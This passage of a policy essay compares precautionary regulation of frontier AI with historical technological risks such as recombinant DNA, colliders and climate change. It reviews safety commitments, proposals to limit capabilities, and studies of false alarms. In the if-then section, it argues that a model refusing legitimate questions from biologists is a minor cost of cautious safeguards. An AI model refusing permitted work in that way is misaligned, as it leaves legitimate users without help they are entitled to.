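Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold by then. The bills' chances may improve after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections.

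### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. Miotti (2026) also calls for a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and argues against waiting for another warning. In *Statement*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), asks governments to halt recursive self-improvement and to license companies only if they guarantee, before development and again before release, that their systems are safe and controllable.

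Testing is too limited for any developer to honestly give such a guarantee. A licensing law would have to specify how much doubt is acceptable, or it would amount to a ban. A ban is also difficult to apply, because a regulator must decide which training run to stop before anyone knows what it will produce. Stopping recursive self-improvement is more practical because inspectors can look for that activity, though they would still have to decide how much help from AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement.

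International support for a ban is limited. In September 2026, twenty-two countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

### If-then commitments

Developers made their own safety promises before these laws existed. One kind, the if-then commitment, is a promise to apply stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. Developers don't bear the burden of the safeguards until tests suggest that the danger is close, so people who expect dangerous models next year and people who expect them in 20 years can accept the same promise.

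Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how this works:

1. The company's policy set a threshold: a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it.
2. Staff tested the model's knowledge and ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.
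3. The company could not say that the model had reached the threshold. But it could not rule this out either, as it had for earlier models.
4. It therefore applied the safeguards, which it called precautionary and provisional. Separate AI systems blocked dangerous answers about weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the trained model from theft.

OpenAI had the same difficulty in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out a dangerous level of cyber capability. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

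How a developer treats doubtful cases matters more than the exact threshold. A developer that applies safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous capability will be more cautious when its tests are poor, while one that waits for proof can release the model without safeguards. The cautious rule will cause some false alarms, such as a model refusing legitimate questions from biologists, but these are minor compared with the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

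The main weakness of these commitments is that the developer writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act help by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. But both let the developer rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and a company can comply more easily by promising less.

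### Capability limits and the antitrust suit

A shared commitment among AI companies would reduce the pressure on each to match the least careful competitor. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

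OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. This seems a strong objection to using perplexity alone, though a limit based on several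 measures might still work.

Such agreements may also be illegal, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

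Calling publicly for a slowdown is weak evidence of a secret deal, and companies are generally free to lobby for regulation together. An agreement between companies to limit capabilities would carry more antitrust risk. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since an exemption for safety could also help the leading companies keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Limits set by law would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

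### Can governments act without a probability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of extinction risk from AI have no sound basis. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of millions of drivers, and astronomers use physics to calculate the risk from an asteroid, but forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable record or theory. They must rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check how good they are at predicting an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates.

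In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) argued that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify. When a new technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he recommended maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He also thought experts could estimate the probability of extinction by breaking it into steps. In his view, they could use chess and Go as evidence that machines will surpass people, existing AI systems as examples of misaligned goals, and the species people have wiped out as evidence of what may happen to a less capable species.

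Some made-up ranges illustrate the limits of this method. Suppose the chance of superhuman AI is between 20% and 80%, the chance that it would then be misaligned is between 10% and 70%, and the chance that this would cause extinction is between 1% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a chance of extinction from misaligned superhuman AI between 0.02% and 28%. Historical examples make all three steps plausible but do little to narrow that range.

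Narayanan and Kapoor therefore seem right about the numbers, and Tokson seems right that a government need not wait for better numbers. But Tokson overstates the survey evidence when he writes that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median in the AI Impacts survey reached 10% on only one wording of the question. He also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweigh its uncertain harms, which is a sensible comparison but one that maximin does not allow.

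The two sides differ most over what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from any source, for example by fixing software flaws faster or preparing for epidemics. With Rishi Bommasani, they wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Building resilience doesn't require an estimate of extinction risk and is useful even if the feared catastrophe never comes, but it helps much less against a disaster that leaves no survivors.

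AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) suggests regulating particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models. That could work well for a medical chatbot, but it would not have covered the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests rather than commercial use.

### How much risk to accept, and how much to spend

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. The society can stop at any time and keep its gains. An extra year of use raises consumption by 10%, but brings an expected loss of 1% of the value of everyone's lives. Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that this ratio starts at six, and it rises as people get richer.

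How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. If γ is 1, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year and reaches ten after 40 years.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

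Economists disagree about γ, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer, so they cannot use Jones's model to determine how much risk is acceptable. In the model, growth alone justifies a large risk only if people keep valuing extra wealth highly. Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way. The largest loss from delaying AI would therefore be slower medical progress.

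In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses the value that American regulators put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of national income per head. Spread over 20 years, that is over 5% of income a year. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output in the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His full model supports spending at least 1% of income a year on reducing AI risk under most of the assumptions he tries, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

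Such spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats that effect as the central unknown. Gan uses assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to ask whether a regulator can limit the danger without letting a rival country overtake. In this scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. The regulator wants to keep the risk close to 1% a month, and a rival would need about a year to catch up.

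Without new safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. If all of the company's computers work on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's lead, so it cannot meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

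The policy Gan studies in most detail is to work only on safety at first and then follow the original development plan. Computing power quadruples every year in the model, so a company that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. At the assumed productivity, they lose 4.1% under the version of the plan with the smallest loss.

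These costs look small compared with the reduction in risk, but nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and the 75% figure is a judgement. A regulator would also need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, because a company that stayed exactly at 1% a month for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Concentrated power

Concentrated power is another countervailing risk, which neither Jones's growth model nor Gan's includes. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would reduce competition and make society depend on a handful of systems. Large companies can also afford approval procedures that would ruin a small one, which is one reason California exempts smaller developers from most of the duties it imposes.

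Leaving companies unregulated may also concentrate power, if one of them automates its research first and pulls far ahead. Even without a licensing law, governments can decide which models people may use, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A law that required published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would probably leave officials less room for favouritism than the export controls did.

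## How the cases compare

The AI rules of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to judge by their results, so the table compares the older cases on the points that mattered most. "Cost of delay" means what society gave up by postponing or cutting back the activity.

| Case | Harm mechanism established? | Safe small-scale test? | Bound from nature? | Reversible? | Who had to comply | Who held the evidence | Cost of delay |
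|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA** | No | Yes, one step at a time | No | The work yes, an escape perhaps not | A few laboratories at first | The scientists involved | Seven months for two types of experiment, then years of costly containment |
| **Frost bacteria** | Only that they might spread | For spread, not rainfall | Weak: similar natural bacteria | Perhaps not | One university and one company | The applicants | Almost three years, for a product that never reached the market |
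| **Modified crops** | For gene spread, not for ruin | Mostly | Weak: natural mutation and ordinary breeding | Crops yes, escaped genes perhaps not | Seed companies and farmers | Companies, later public researchers too | Health benefits of Golden Rice, amount disputed |
| **Enhanced pathogens** | Yes | No | No | No | A small number of laboratories | The laboratories | Possible loss of pandemic warning |
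| **Mirror life** | In theory | Separate steps only | No | No | A few research groups | The scientists who might have built it | Very little |
| **Self-replicating nanomachines** | In theory | No | Partial: limits on energy and heat | Probably not | Nobody yet | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| **Nanoparticles** | For some materials | Yes, in cells and animals | No | Sales yes, released particles often not | Many manufacturers | Manufacturers and public researchers | Small for a food whitener, larger for medicines |
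| **Colliders** | In disputed theory | No | Yes: old stars | No | One laboratory at a time | Mostly the physicists involved | None, since no court halted them |
| **Climate change** | Yes | No | For climate sensitivity, not ocean currents | Only over centuries | Nearly every country | Mostly public researchers | Higher energy costs, amount disputed |
| **Solar geoengineering** | Partly | For particles, not rainfall | Partial: volcanic eruptions | Yes, but stopping suddenly is dangerous | A few groups so far | Researchers and a few companies | Little so far |
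| **Frontier AI** | For misuse more than loss of control | For abilities, not loss of control | No | Not once a model's files are public | A few leading companies | Mostly the companies | Possibly large medical and economic benefits |

### Patterns and exceptions

Voluntary halts held where few people could break them and those people lost little by complying, as with recombinant DNA and mirror life. Cutting emissions requires nearly every country to act and has proved much harder, although the mechanism of harm is better established than in most of the other cases. Some halts never happened even though one of these conditions was met. CERN could have stopped its collider alone but saw no reason to, and no government adopted a moratorium on free-foraging replicators, although almost nothing would have been given up. The European halt on modified crops lasted even though large companies opposed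 it, because a few governments could block every approval.

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson treats knowledge of a risk and the ability to control it as separate conditions. Collingridge expected people to lose control of a technology as they learned about it, but Parson argues that this tension is much weaker in some cases than in others. For recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and colliders, he finds very poor knowledge but strong control, because a small community of scientists depended largely on public money. Control is harder when someone discovers a new mechanism of harm in a product already in wide use, or when a single name, such as "nanomaterials", covers many different technologies.

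Parson's grouping of gain-of-function research with colliders is less convincing. Everyone accepts that a lethal, contagious virus could cause a pandemic, and much of the disagreement is therefore about how often laboratories have accidents. Better accident records could narrow that disagreement, but they could not show whether a collider can make a dangerous black hole.

In only two cases did natural evidence put a strong limit on how bad the harm could be. The survival of old stars limits how dangerous colliders could be, and evidence from the last ice age limits how high climate sensitivity could be. Such evidence applies only to harms that resemble natural ones. Natural pandemics show that an engineered virus could be terrible, but they don't set a limit on how terrible it could be.

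Small tests worked best when researchers could study the steps towards a harm one at a time. They were of little use for studying effects that appear only at scale, such as changes in rainfall from frost bacteria or geoengineering.

In most of the cases, the people who wanted to go ahead also held much of the best evidence, because whoever builds something usually knows most about it. Outsiders therefore had to trust claims they could not easily check. The white dwarf argument partly avoided this problem for colliders, because any astronomer could examine the same stars. Climate science is the clearest exception, since most of its data is public and it has many independent research groups. This openness helped scientists narrow their estimates, but it did not make governments agree on what to do.

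### Three things judges have done

In these disputes, courts required an agency to examine a risk, allowed an authority to act on one, or ordered an authority to act.

| Role | Cases in which judges did this | Cases in which they declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand that an agency examine a risk** | *Heckler* (frost bacteria), *Save Our Ecosystems* (herbicides), *Massachusetts* (greenhouse gases), both nanosilver cases, the titanium dioxide dust case | *Sancho* (the American collider suit), *Methow Valley* (worst-case analysis) |
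| **Permit an authority to act** | *Ethyl* (leaded petrol), *Coalition for Responsible Regulation* (the 2009 climate finding), *Pfizer* and *Alpharma* (antibiotics in feed) | *Fidenato* (Italy's maize ban), *EC-Biotech* (national crop bans, before a trade panel) |
| **Order an authority to act** | *Urgenda* (Dutch emissions), the Philippine rulings on Bt eggplant and Golden Rice | The German collider case |

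A demand that an agency examine a danger needs the least evidence, because the judge does not have to decide whether the danger is real. It can still stop a project for years while the agency carries out the examination. When the question is permission, judges have usually wanted scientific support for the feared mechanism, and have then let the authority decide how much risk is acceptable.

A court should need the most evidence when it orders precaution, because the judge replaces the government's view of acceptable risk with her own. *Urgenda* comes close to meeting that standard, since scientists had established the mechanism and governments had repeatedly endorsed the range from which the target came. The Philippine rulings do not come close, since the courts stopped the crops largely because doubt remained. Under *Pfizer*, that doubt would barely have justified allowing a government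 to take precautions.

Some cases fit more than one role. *Massachusetts* confirmed that the EPA had the power to regulate greenhouse gases, but its immediate effect was to make the agency decide whether they were dangerous. *Confédération paysanne* was close to an order, because the court held that existing law already required governments to regulate gene-edited plants. The International Court of Justice declared a duty to protect the climate but could not order any country to fulfil it.

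### Missed dangers

These cases are too few to show whether regulators are generally too cautious or not cautious enough. Several research groups have therefore studied larger sets of technologies.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and antibiotics in animal feed. In all 14 cases, governments had regarded the activity as harmless at the usual levels of exposure until evidence of harm emerged. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured workers. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a century later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

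In most of the 14 cases, action came late because of misplaced certainty that an activity was harmless. The agency's director thought a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trustworthy information. That view fits the history of climate policy better than that of colliders, where the main difficulty was the evidence.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added 20 case studies, according to *Early Warning*, a notice from the United Nations disaster programme UN-SPIDER. It extended the project to disputed hazards such as modified crops and nanotechnology, but most of its cases were again missed dangers.

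The two volumes provide good evidence of how regulators miss dangers but little evidence of how often they do. For the first volume, the agency deliberately chose hazards whose effects were already well known. Most of the authors had also taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but found none of them suitable.

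### Alleged false alarms

The second volume tried to fill this gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and most came from a few books.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national reviews, and then at journal articles. If the reviews disagreed, they usually rejected the claim of a false alarm.

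| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 |
| **Confirmed false alarm** | **4** |

The four confirmed cases were all American:

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force. It did much less damage than expected.
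- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease.
- In 1977 regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- From the late 1960s regulators held back approval for irradiating food to kill bacteria.

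Only the last two restricted a product. The swine flu programme is also a clear example of a countervailing risk, because the precaution itself probably injured people.

Hansen and Tickner's count does not establish their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between". They confirmed 4 of 88 complaints of false alarm, which does not show what share of precautions were unnecessary. If the 32 undecided cases all proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each of them, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. Another 32 cases had a clear verdict of real risk or false alarm, and one in eight of those was a false alarm.

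The standards of proof were also unequal. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the study called highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, such as that a company had contaminated its own product or that regulators had made cautious assumptions. A study using such criteria could miss false alarms even if they were common. The objection is serious, although Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also suspect that companies deliberately spread exaggerated claims of over-regulation, which would help explain why so many complaints failed.

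The list of 88 cases is also incomplete. It omits the fear about recombinant DNA in laboratory *E. coli*, which would probably meet both conditions for a false alarm.

### Europe and the United States

Another way to avoid hand-picking cases is to choose them at random. Jonathan Wiener, an American law professor, and his co-editors did this for *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), which compares regulation in Europe and the United States. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. The researchers collected hundreds of published lists of risks, merged the duplicates to get 2,878 risks, and drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded which side regulated each risk more strictly, scoring +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States and 0 for a tie. They then gave less weight to scores they were unsure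 of.

The average over all the risks and years was 0.04, too close to zero to indicate a real difference. In *The Reality of Precaution*, a summary of the book, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) report that the United States was more precautionary on 36 risks, Europe on 31, and they were equal on 21. The researchers could not score the other 12. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the change was no larger than the effect of three to six of the 100 risks switching sides.

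David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) argues instead that American rules were stricter until about 1990 and European rules were stricter after that. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) that Vogel had relied on prominent cases, and that only 5% of the risks in their sample showed such a reversal. Europe had become more cautious about modified food and climate change, for example, but the United States had become more cautious about mad cow disease, tobacco smoke and terrorism.

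Wiener and his colleagues have the better evidence about regulation in general. It is much less useful for possible catastrophes, because their average gives every risk equal weight, whether it comes from roller coasters or rising seas. Europe was stricter on the entries closest to the cases here, genetic engineering and sea level rise. But genetic engineering appears in four overlapping entries with identical scores, so one difference may have been counted four times. The study also covered only written rules, not how well officials enforced them. Even equal scores would not show that either side had chosen the right amount of precaution, since both could be too strict or too lax.

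### What the record leaves out

Random selection also cannot include risks that nobody listed. Cases usually enter the record because somebody raised an alarm or harm occurred, which affects what historians can learn from them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that regulators restrict 40 of those and 100 of the harmless ones.

| | Restricted | Permitted |
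|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 40 prevented harms | 10 missed dangers |
| **Harmless** | 100 false alarms | 850 uneventful technologies |

A historian who starts from known disasters, as the European Environment Agency did, will find ten missed dangers and no false alarms, while a critic who starts from restrictions will find 140 cases in which the feared harm never happened. The restriction was right in 40 of those cases, but a prevented catastrophe can look like a false alarm because it has no victims to count. Lost benefits are also hard to see, because nobody can identify the patients an abandoned medicine would have cured.

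Researchers can sometimes learn part of what would have happened under a different rule. Regulators may relax a rule and see whether harm follows, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Researchers can also compare regions that made different choices, as North America and Europe did with genetically modified food. But this comparison works only if the harm stays in the region where the activity takes place. A pandemic that began in one laboratory would also reach countries that had banned the research.

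The bias is greatest when the feared catastrophe is global. Parson admits that the apparent successes with recombinant DNA and colliders might have been cases of "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky". A decision with a 10% chance of catastrophe would still look like a success nine times out of ten, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the failure.

If researchers listed serious alarms before anyone knew the outcomes, the list would include alarms that were later forgotten, which would remove some of this bias. They would still need evidence about the mechanism to distinguish catastrophes that precaution prevented from those that could never have happened.
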